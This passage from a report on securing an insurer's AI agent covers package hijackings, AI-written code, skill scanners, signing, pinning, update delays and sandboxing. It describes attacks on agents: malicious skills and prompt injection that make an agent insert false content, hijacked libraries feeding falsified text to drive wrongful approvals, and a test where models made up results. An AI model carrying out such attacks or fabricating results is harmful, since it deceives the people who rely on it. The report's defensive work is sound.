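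The formula treats hijackings as independent, which they often aren't. The campaign that reached Mistral hit more than 170 npm packages, including 42 from TanStack and 65 from the software company UiPath. Suppose the insurer's 200 packages came from ten publishers, 20 from each, and an attacker who breached a publisher always hijacked all 20. If each publisher had a 0.05% chance of being breached in a year, the insurer's yearly risk would be about 0.5%, not 9.5%. Replacing 18 packages from every publisher would leave 20 packages and the same risk. Replacing all the packages from nine publishers would also leave 20, but would cut the risk to 0.05%. The number of separate publishers a team trusts may therefore matter more than the number of packages.

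Some packages are also more likely to be hijacked than others. Attackers hijacked LiteLLM twice in 2026, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* says gateway libraries attract attackers because of the keys they hold. (Mozilla.ai, which published the article, offers a competing library.) If LiteLLM had a 5% yearly chance of being hijacked and the other 199 packages kept their 0.05%, the total would be about 14%. Replacing LiteLLM alone would lower it to 9.5%, about the same benefit as replacing 100 ordinary packages. The insurer uses LiteLLM only to switch between two providers, so a replacement may be simple enough to write in-house.

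The assumption that a hijacked package and an exploited bug cause equal losses could be wrong in either direction. A hijacked package can steal every credential on a machine, whereas a bug in the insurer's own code may only stop the agent. If a hijacking cost four times as much as an exploited bug, the new code could add about 34 points of risk before the insurer was worse off. But a mistake in the code that checks which patient's records a request may open could expose every patient's records.

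The starting risk also depends on how the insurer installs packages. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, Microsoft's framework and `mistralai` were available for about three hours at most. A team that pins its versions and updates slowly would usually avoid installing releases like these, so its starting risk would be well below 9.5% and it would gain less from rewriting code in-house.

### Replacing libraries with a model's help

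Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, tried Karpathy's idea on a larger scale. They had language models write 44 Python modules, most of them replacements for popular libraries, using only the standard library that comes with Python. The 39 libraries they compared with their replacements brought in a total of 88 packages, containing 1.46 million lines of code. Those packages had 128 maintainer accounts on PyPI, any of which an attacker might take over.

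For each module, a developer wrote down what it should do. One model session then wrote the code while another wrote tests without seeing that code. Modules for narrow jobs, such as retrying a failed request, usually took about ten minutes. Large modules, such as a full web client, took more than an hour and always needed a person to decide on the design.

All 44 modules passed the project's own tests, which compared many of them directly with the originals. Tests that people had written separately gave more mixed results:

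| Module | Separate tests passed |
|---|---|
| YAML, a configuration format | 67 of 67 |
| Settings files | 53 of 56 |
| Markdown, a text format | 80 of 110 |
| Retrying failed operations | 7 of 36 |
| File locking | 0 of 13 |

Ding and Stevens attribute the last two scores to differences in names and interfaces, which their specifications had left open. These differences are less worrying than wrong behaviour, but a developer would still have to change the program that uses the module.

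About two-thirds of the modules ran faster than the originals or took at most twice as long. The rest mostly replaced libraries that run their slowest work in compiled code. For example, encryption written purely in Python was 300 to 17,000 times slower. Ding and Stevens advise keeping the outside library in such cases.

The experiment measured how much outside code a team can remove, but it didn't test the new code for security flaws. The replaced libraries had no known CVEs in the versions tested, so the rewrite removed only the risk of future hijackings and undiscovered flaws. A team that copies these modules still relies on outside code, though it has fewer files to read and no package that updates itself.

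The insurer could reasonably replace a library that retries failed requests with its own code. Replacing its document reader makes much less sense, because PDF is a complicated format and the files come from strangers.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Most tests of AI-written code have found many security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on real requests for new features in open-source projects. The agents often produced working features, but most of their solutions contained vulnerabilities. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

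Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, used newer models to build whole applications. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications, from a page that greets the user by name to systems with several types of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, built each one twice, once from a prompt that only described the application and once from a prompt that added a paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords and checking all user input. Andročec ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

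| Measure | Ordinary prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings in 200 applications | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity findings in its dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

After adjusting for the agent, programming language and complexity, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced findings by 35%. It worked about equally well with both agents. But the applications also had twice as many direct dependencies, and high-severity findings rose overall, from 301 to 398.

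The agents had treated the requirements as features to build. Among JavaScript applications with no user accounts, 95% of those built with the security paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% of those built without it. Three packages accounted for all 220 high-severity dependency findings from newly added packages. Twelve applications used alternatives to these packages and had no high-severity dependency findings. Andročec noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, and twelve applications is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a developer should tell the agent which packages to use.

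The drop from 103 to 54 may matter more than the rise in dependency findings, because Li and colleagues found that flaws in a ClawHub skill's own code were much easier to reach than flaws in its dependencies. The scanners' findings are only possible flaws, and Andročec did not confirm that any were exploitable. He also did not compare the applications with ones written by people, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's code is more or less safe than a developer's or an established library's.

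It does show that in-house code can increase a team's dependence on outside code. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) likewise found that models use third-party libraries more often than standard ones. Ding and Stevens cite research in which each declared dependency brought in a median of eight to ten others. Three extra direct dependencies could mean about 30 extra packages. At the invented rate of 0.05% per package, they would add about 1.5 percentage points to the insurer's yearly risk, though the increase would probably be lower because many packages share dependencies.

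Developers may not ask for secure code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them do security-related tasks with an AI assistant. None included security requirements in their first prompt, even though some had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. They tended to think about security later, while reviewing the code. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but the result suggests that Andročec's ordinary prompt is closer to normal practice.

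### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes write code that imports a nonexistent package. Normally the installation fails and the developer corrects the name. But Ding and Stevens point to research by Spracklen and colleagues (2025) showing that an attacker can register an invented name on PyPI before the developer tries to install it. The installation then succeeds and brings in the attacker's code.

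Suppose the insurer asks a model for code that reads diagnosis codes, and the model makes up a plausible package name and imports it. If an attacker has registered that name on PyPI, checking that the package exists wouldn't help. The insurer would have to check who publishes it and how long it has existed, or let its coding agent install only from an approved list.

Ding and Stevens avoided the problem by restricting their models to the standard library, which comes with Python. A team that follows Karpathy's advice this strictly gets the same protection, but just asking a model to write the agent doesn't provide it.

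### Who checks the coding agent

One supposed benefit of having less code is that developers can read it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that many struggle to keep up. The researchers recruited people through social media, referrals and a paid survey site in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and suspiciously fast responses.

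Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. This resembles the comprehension debt that Lyu and colleagues described.

A coding agent can also do harm without leaving anything in the code. It might read a file of passwords or send data to a website while it works. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without looking closely. They found that 36% often did so for internet access, outside APIs and connected tools, and 21% often did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

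Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about these actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

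The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, its sample doesn't represent developers in general, and it didn't count attacks or leaks. A quick approval may also be sensible if the agent is working in a sandbox with nothing to steal.

Still, hasty approvals could put the insurer at risk while a coding agent replaces the company's dependencies. Stolen credentials could also let an attacker change the team's own code, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

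### Maintenance without outside bug reports

Some developers now paste a library's files into their own project and adapt them. Eidhof, in *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects*, calls this "melting" the dependency into the code and says "you start owning the code the moment you integrate". From then on, the original author's fixes don't reach the team's copy, as happened when SGLang copied code from vLLM. Code that a model has rewritten may be even harder to trace to its source.

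A rewritten function also has fewer people looking for mistakes in it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 public security advisories for OpenClaw. They covered every level of the system, including the filter that controls which commands the agent may run. That filter could parse a command's text incorrectly. The insurer's team could easily make the same mistake in its own command filter, and outsiders would be unlikely to find and report it.

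LiteLLM pays outside researchers who report supply-chain problems or ways to use its gateway without logging in. The insurer could hire testers too, but it would bear the whole cost. Outside reports help only teams that install the fixes, and most developers of ClawHub skills with outdated packages didn't install them.

Public code doesn't guarantee good testing either. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The projects' tests rarely covered attacks or failures that involve several tools. In 152 of the projects, the agent could do similar things in more than one way, so a safeguard on one way might not cover another. For example, an agent blocked from deleting a file with its file tool might still be able to delete it with a typed command.

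A small in-house agent could avoid some of this by having fewer tools. The insurer's agent needs to look up policies and file approvals, and if its developers never give it a general command tool, they don't have to secure one. They could also leave that tool out of a framework-based agent if they know which tools the framework enables.

### No matched comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study that builds the same agent both in-house and with a framework and then compares the security of the two versions. The closest experiments compare two frameworks or two ways of connecting tools.

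Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built a fictional university's information system twice, once with AutoGen and once with CrewAI. Both versions had seven cooperating agents with the same roles and database access. They tried 13 attacks against each version with each of five models. The AutoGen version refused 34 of the 65 attempts (52.3%), and the CrewAI version refused 20 (30.8%).

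The framework therefore seems to affect how an agent responds to an attack. AutoGen's agents hand the whole conversation to one another, whereas CrewAI keeps one agent in charge of the rest, which might explain some of the difference. But the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and a refusal rate is a poor measure of security. One of the 13 "attacks" was an ordinary request for a student's data, meant as a baseline. In some other cases, the model made up a result instead of refusing or carrying out the attack.

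*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) compared direct function calling, in which the program describes its own tools to the model, with tools connected through MCP. Simple attacks worked 45.3% of the time with direct calls and 38.7% with MCP. Combinations of several attacks worked 91% to 96% of the time. In-house agents often call tools directly, but so do many frameworks, so the result doesn't favour either in-house code or frameworks.

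Neither experiment included a hijacked package, which was Karpathy's main concern. In a fair comparison, equally skilled teams would build the two versions of the agent with the same model, tools and permissions. Researchers would then attack the agents through incoming text and plant a harmful release among their dependencies. They would also follow both teams for a year or more to include the effects of new releases and maintenance.

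## Tests of auditing: inventories, scanners, signatures and delayed updates

The insurer will install some outside components whether it writes its own agent loop or uses a framework. It can list them, scan them, check who published them, and wait before accepting new releases. Researchers have tested scanners and version pinning fairly thoroughly. They have tested inventories and signatures less, but the attacks of 2026 show what those measures would have caught.

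### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, first covered ordinary packages and later added fields for models and datasets, including training data. Prompts are harder to list because a team that copies one from a web page often has no version number or publisher to record.

An entry for the insurer's letter-summarising skill might look like this:

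```
component:    letter-summary skill
version:      1.4.0
source:       ClawHub
fingerprint:  SHA-256 value for each file
needs:        a PDF library, a language model
```

The fingerprint is a short value that a program calculates from a file. If anyone edits the file, the value changes.

This entry doesn't show whether anyone has read the skill. A list can describe every component correctly and still include a credential thief or a backdoored model. The list becomes useful when somebody reports a problem. On March 24, a complete list would have let the insurer find out within minutes whether its agent contained LiteLLM 1.82.8, but it wouldn't have stopped the installation.

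Lists are also often incomplete. FutureSearch's copy of LiteLLM came with a plugin in an engineer's code editor. A list of the company's products would normally leave out such a plugin. A list drawn from declared dependencies would miss the unsafe file that SGLang copied from vLLM.

The configuration files that guide coding agents rarely appear in any inventory. Madatha built a system that fingerprints each file, logs changes and produces a bill of materials. The system enforced its rules in small tests with 10 to 20 deliberate violations each. These tests show that the software works as designed, but not that it would help developers or stop a real attacker. Madatha also found that fewer than 1% of the configuration files specified the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. The first figure is uncertain because the program that searched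 for these permissions was unreliable.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

*MalSkillBench* is the most detailed test of skill scanners. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which the researchers treated as harmless. Real attackers published 703 of the malicious skills, and 27 came from the scanners' own test suites. A language model with its safety refusals removed wrote the other 3,214, using real malware and known prompt-injection texts as examples.

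The researchers ran each generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox. They kept skills with harmful code only if the harmful action took place. For skills that relied on written instructions, another model judged the agent's response. These skills also qualified if the agent recognised the attack and refused, so the benchmark includes some attacks that never worked on the agent.

They then tested nine scanners in 12 configurations. The table shows six of these.

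| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

Scanners that use a language model read a skill's instructions and scripts together, so they catch attacks that contain no recognisable malware. But many harmless skills also install helpers, run commands or ask for API keys, and these scanners often flag them.

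The false alarms would take up most of a reviewer's time. Suppose the insurer scanned 1,000 skills, nine of them malicious, about the share Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub. At the benchmark's rates, Sentry's scanner would probably catch all nine and flag about 230 harmless skills. VirusTotal would flag about one harmless skill but catch only two of the nine.

VirusTotal raised few false alarms partly because the researchers chose harmless skills that had all passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal. The researchers also didn't check these skills by hand, so a few of the other scanners' "false" alarms could point to real attacks.

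#### Attacks that scanners miss

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills from real attackers, catching 87.9%. Most of these skills used fake prerequisites, like those in the ClawHavoc campaign, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware this way, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials by other means. A scanner can therefore score well on last year's attacks because they were nearly all alike.

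Most scanners had more trouble detecting attacks in written instructions than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of attacks that involved code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. Its weakest result was 35.8%, on skills that make an agent insert false or biased content into its answers. Such a skill could make the insurer's agent leave important facts out of its letter summaries.

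According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but in the detailed results Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of these attacks. Its main weakness was false alarms. Instruction-based attacks were also less reliable for the attacker. Of the generated ones, 75.8% passed the sandbox test, compared with 94.5% of those that used code.

Tools designed for other purposes did worse. GuardDog, which looks for malicious Python and npm packages, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. DataSentinel, a defence against prompt injection, caught 99.7% but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector caught more attacks, but the pairs that caught nearly all of them also tended to flag most harmless skills.

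A second benchmark, *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), found a similar trade-off. It contains 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from 13 public sources. The three ready-made scanners tested on it gave fewer false alarms only by missing many more attacks. The collection also shows how much attackers copy, since its 7,539 distinct malicious skills, before a final round of exclusions, could be grouped by structure into 4,588 families.

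Both benchmarks use fixed collections of skills. An attacker can run a public scanner before publishing and revise the skill until it passes, so detection rates against a determined attacker would probably be lower. A clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe, particularly if the skill contains little code.

### Signatures and build records

To sign a file, a publisher uses a private key to create a signature that matches only that file. Users check the signature with a public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign files without storing a private key for years. The publisher, or its release pipeline, proves its identity by logging in, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log.

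Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. SLSA, a supply-chain security framework, defines levels of protection for these statements, from having one at all to producing it on a build system that resists tampering. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a similar method for signing all the files in a model, including weights and settings.

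If the insurer checks a downloaded model against its original developer's signature, it will detect an altered chat template. But a stranger who republishes the model can sign the altered version under another name, and that signature will also be valid, so the insurer has to know whose signature to expect. Even the original developer can sign backdoored weights after unknowingly training the model on poisoned data.

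In March, attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM releases from outside the project's usual pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its Trusted Publisher system helps users notice such releases, because a genuine one comes with a signed record from the usual pipeline. LiteLLM adopted the system only after the attack, so a missing record in March wouldn't have looked unusual.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline signed the October release. When the company introduced image signing after March, it told users that signatures would let them verify that images "came from us", which was also true of the malicious images. The October attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to publish a malicious package, although Mozilla.ai had written in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could use a compromised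 developer account to publish one.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and moved to signing without a stored key in November. An attacker can no longer steal a permanent key, but one who controls the pipeline could still obtain a valid signature.

Mozilla.ai also recommends comparing a published package with the project's public source code. This would have revealed the malicious code in March, when LiteLLM's public repository was clean. It would probably have worked in October too, because the pipeline had fetched its code from the attacker's repository instead of the genuine one. The comparison takes effort, since legitimate packages often contain files generated by the build. The insurer might do it for its gateway library but not for 200 packages at every update.

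### The dispute over pinning

Developers disagree about whether pinning is worth the missed fixes. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that a 2023 survey of 17 experts and 134 developers ranked pinning among the top three safeguards for usefulness relative to cost. In a 2020 survey, most npm developers preferred version ranges ("floating" versions).

He and colleagues tested both approaches by simulating installations of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. They reconstructed what npm would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. For each project, they calculated one result with its real version rules and another with every direct dependency pinned. They assumed that developers made no manual updates during the year.

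| Average per project | Original rules | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links that accept new versions automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates received | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning barely reduced the number of places where a malicious update could enter, because a project can pin only the packages it asks for directly. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. The drawbacks were larger, as pinning left projects with 27% more vulnerable dependencies and 47% more outdated ones than floating versions did.

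In large projects, pinning could even increase the exposure. He and colleagues estimated its effect with a regression, in which *size* is the total number of packages:

```
effect of pinning on ln(floating links + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(size)

  20 packages:   about 23% fewer floating links
 200 packages:   about 7% fewer
1000 packages:   about 6% more
```

With these rounded numbers, the effect changes sign at about 480 packages. He et al. report 498, and 26% of their GitHub projects were at least that large. The sign changes because npm can install several versions of the same package. If one component requires exactly version 1.2.0 and another needs a newer one, npm installs both, and each may bring in further packages whose versions are not fixed.

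The reversal doesn't apply to most other package managers, including Python's pip, which installs only one version of each package. With those managers, He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to help slightly but cause more version conflicts. Their measure also counts possible attack routes, not actual attacks. Pinning LiteLLM itself protects a team much more against a hijacked LiteLLM release than an average over hundreds of packages suggests.

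For finished applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file, which fixes the version of every package, including indirect dependencies. Only 44% of the GitHub projects they sampled had saved one with their code. According to PyPI, a secure lock file must also include a fingerprint for each package, so the output of `pip freeze` isn't enough. The installer uses the fingerprints to reject a file that someone has replaced without changing the version number.

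Lock files give the insurer the benefit that pinning direct dependencies mostly doesn't. They don't help a team that updates the lock file while a malicious release is available, because the file then records the malware's version and fingerprint as correct. Someone also has to keep the lock file up to date. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) uses the term "stale pin" for a package that a developer left on an old version when a newer one existed at release time.

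He and colleagues also simulated a shared approach, in which the maintainers of 100 important npm packages review every update and pin the safe ones. This reduced the average reach of an attack by 30%. If npm also let those maintainers pin transitive packages for everyone who uses their packages, the reduction would be about 76%. Both results assume that the maintainers recognise every malicious update immediately, which is optimistic.

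### Waiting before an update

A team can update regularly and still avoid most hijacked releases by waiting a few days before it installs anything new. Developers call this delay a cooldown. The installer ignores any release uploaded more recently than the limit allows. If the registry withdraws a bad release before the delay ends, the team never receives it.

PyPI's timeline of the March attack corrects earlier accounts. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours 32 minutes, rather than the roughly 40 minutes LiteLLM had stated. Downloads of the malicious versions exceeded 119,000, about two and a half times the number FutureSearch had counted over a 46-minute period. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were automatically fetching the newest version.

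Attackers also used the Trivy compromise to hijack telnyx, a Python package for a communications service. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine it. The malicious releases of `mistralai`, Microsoft's agent-framework and LiteLLM's October version stayed on PyPI for less time. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided all four, with at least 20 hours to spare.

A longer delay protects against attacks that take longer to discover. Andrew Nesbitt, in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks. In eight, the malicious release was available for less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have blocked them. The sample includes only discovered attacks, and malware that stays inactive for a month could outlast any practical delay.

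Automatic updates without a delay can spread malware quickly. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, added one to a public project within five minutes of the upload. GitGuardian, which sells security software, found at least 895 public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version.

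If every team waited to install updates, fewer users would notice an attack early. FutureSearch discovered the March malware because an engineer there had installed it. But security companies scan new releases whether or not customers install them, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx. A universal delay would make everyone more dependent on these scans, and nobody seems to have measured how much longer attacks would then go unnoticed.

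#### The cost of late security fixes

Delaying every release also delays fixes, which matters most when attackers know about the flaw. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch as a blueprint for exploiting the flaw it fixes. A three-day delay gives them three more days to do so. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that a delay also doesn't protect against accidental flaws, because these can remain in a package for years after any waiting period ends.

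PyPI recommends a three-day delay together with a vulnerability scanner, and notes that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the delay for security updates by default. Dependabot starts a security update only after someone publishes a security advisory, so an attacker can't get the exemption just by calling a malicious release an urgent fix. However, a real fix without an advisory also has to wait. Hugging Face's fix for Transformers, for example, had no public CVE entry at first.

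A delay of a few days is short compared with how late many projects already are in adopting security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that Java projects using Dependabot adopted fixes sooner, but many were still very late. A team that updates automatically after a short delay may therefore get fixes sooner than it does now.

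Package tools now make it easy to delay updates. Willison (2026) lists seven, including pip and npm, that added or improved the option between September 2025 and April 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135, or about 9%, had adopted Dependabot's delay option in its first ten months. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason, and most adopters chose a delay of seven days.

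Tanaka and colleagues didn't test whether the delays prevented any attacks. Their data ended in April 2026, when projects that hadn't set a delay still got none. GitHub has since made a three-day delay the default for Dependabot's ordinary updates, as Willison notes, so many more projects now wait without having chosen to.

A delay in pip covers only Python packages, so it wouldn't have kept out LiteLLM's malicious container images in October. The insurer could avoid those by identifying an image by its fingerprint instead of a label such as `main-stable`. The insurer's connection to the vendor's MCP server has no version to delay.

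### Private mirrors and internal approval

A company can also stop its computers from installing packages directly from PyPI and make them use a private mirror instead. Mozilla.ai recommends a mirror that offers only approved versions. Developers request anything new, and a security team checks it before adding it. The mirror also blocks the installation of packages whose names a model invented.

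A mirror that copies every package provides little protection and can preserve malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major public mirrors of PyPI. The company needs a way to delete a package from its mirror when PyPI removes it, and to find computers where it is already installed.

Approval also takes staff time. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial in which a detector monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company. The researchers set it to tolerate many false alarms so that it would miss fewer attacks. It averaged 1.24 false alarms a day, which they estimate would take a few minutes to check. The workload is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of attacks the detector would catch. Skill scanners with a similar approach would probably need much more review, judging by their results on *MalSkillBench*.

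Some suppliers now run private registries. LiteLLM releases fixes for its most severe flaws in its private registry first, so that users can install them before the public patch reveals the problem. Teams that use only the public release get those fixes later. Users of the private registry still have to trust LiteLLM, because it builds the packages.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Most official guidance on AI supply chains is voluntary and fairly general. Madatha notes that NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI risk framework in 2023 and its generative AI profile in 2024, before coding agents that use tools became widespread. The 2024 profile emphasises human oversight and mapping risks. A preliminary NIST profile from 2025 applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, including agents. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on agent standards, covering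 how agents identify themselves, what they may access and how to monitor them.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report.

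Most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take due care when adding outside components, including open-source ones, and report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer. They will also have to produce a bill of materials, but it needs to cover only top-level dependencies. A vendor could meet that minimum with a list that omits a gateway library installed as a dependency of another package.

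The Act wouldn't generally apply to an agent that the insurer builds and runs only for itself, because the insurer doesn't put it on the market. A vendor that sold the same agent as a software product would have to comply. The manufacturer's duties also don't apply to volunteers who publish a package without a commercial purpose, so the insurer can't rely on the Act to make the developers of its document reader report a flaw.

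## Tests of isolation: limiting what a bad component can reach

A harmful component can pass an audit. LiteLLM's malicious October release, for example, had a valid signature from the project's own pipeline. Isolation limits what a harmful component can read, change and send after the team has installed it.

### The layers

A container gives a program its own view of a machine's files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Many agent sandboxes use microVMs, virtual machines with a stripped-down kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud services use them too.

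File limits control which folders a program can open, and an outbound allowlist controls which addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs both. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any key it can read. It could also escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

A separate service can hold the credentials. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests. The proxy checks each request, including which branch of the code the agent wants to change, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

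A team can also give each tool its own identity and permissions, so that the insurer's policy-lookup tool can't file approvals. These permissions can be temporary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. As a last layer, a person approves actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

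A sandbox restricts only the programs inside it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes file and network limits for the tool that runs shell commands. To contain a hijacked library, the insurer would have to sandbox the whole agent.

### A hijacked document reader

Suppose an attacker hijacks the insurer's document reader and adds a credential stealer like the one in Microsoft's agent-framework. If every part of the agent runs as one program on a cloud server, the stealer can take both model providers' keys, the password to the claims system and the server's cloud identity.

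Suppose the insurer's team splits the agent across three containers. The first has no keys or network connection and runs the document reader, which receives one PDF at a time and returns text. The second runs the control loop, which reaches the models through a credential service that adds the providers' keys. The third runs the claims tools under an identity that can only look up policies and file approvals for open cases.

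| What the stealer looks for | What blocks it | What may still be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The credential service keeps the providers' keys out of the agent's environment | Any secret the container itself needs, such as the control loop's pass to the credential service |
| Credential files | File limits keep developers' home folders and cloud settings out of the container | Files that somebody copied into the container by mistake |
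| Other processes' secrets | Separate containers hide one another's processes | Programs in the same container, or on the whole machine if the attacker escapes through a kernel flaw |
| Cloud identity tokens | Network rules block the local address that issues them, and each tool has a narrow identity | Everything the container's own identity permits, if the container can reach that address |

Mistakes with credential files are easy to make. According to Read, the November malware searched the folders `/app` and `/workspace`, where containers often keep a program's own code, for settings files that might contain passwords.

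Cloud tokens need separate attention because programs request them from an address inside the cloud provider's network, so a firewall that filters only internet traffic may not block the request. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but malware that is still running can request a new one.

An outbound allowlist would have stopped the November theft even if every other layer had failed. The malware sent everything it collected in one request to a fixed address, and it had no fallback if that request failed. But other attackers may use an address that the allowlist permits.

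### Theft and fraud through allowed channels

The insurer would be much more exposed if the attacker hijacked its gateway library. A gateway has to read the letters and send them to model providers, so the insurer can't cut off its network access. An ordinary allowlist wouldn't prevent theft either, because it doesn't distinguish between accounts at the same provider. A malicious gateway could use the attacker's key to upload letters to the attacker's account at a permitted provider, and the attacker could collect them there.

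A separate credential service could prevent this by replacing whatever key the gateway supplies with the insurer's own. But companies often keep their keys in the gateway itself, which can't provide this protection against its own code. A small in-house proxy could hold the keys instead.

The isolated document reader can still do harm too, because the agent relies on the text it returns. A hijacked reader could falsely add that a patient had already tried two cheaper drugs, and the agent might then approve a treatment that the policy doesn't cover. This wouldn't break any file, network or credential rule. The claims tool would file an approval for an open case, as designed, and a wrapper API like the one an interviewed team built would accept it.

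The insurer has to check the decision itself to catch this. It could cap the amount that can be approved automatically, or run a sample of letters through a second reader built by different developers. Clerks who review cases should see the original PDF, since a summary based on false text would repeat the error.

### What tests of sandboxes found

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products with default settings on the same type of Linux server. They tested whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features associated with past attacks, and checked how quickly each product adopted updates to its isolation software.

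| Product | Type of isolation | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Updates to the isolating software, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | Continuous |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM | 7 | Last update 399 days earlier |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | Every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | Default installation had the latest fixes |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | Last update more than 471 days earlier |

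These counts don't rank the products by safety. A reachable feature may have no exploitable flaw, and a microVM's own kernel handles many requests that a container would send to the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine their measurements into one score. Their results show, however, that the type of isolation isn't enough to judge a product. A sandbox is another third-party component that someone has to keep up to date, and a microVM with year-old software may contain flaws that the software's developers have long since fixed.

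Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say which design works best. One design, IsolateGPT, separates third-party apps from one another and increased the running time of most queries by less than 30%. Rashidi also confirmed a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious code repository steal API keys before the user had agreed to trust the repository. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

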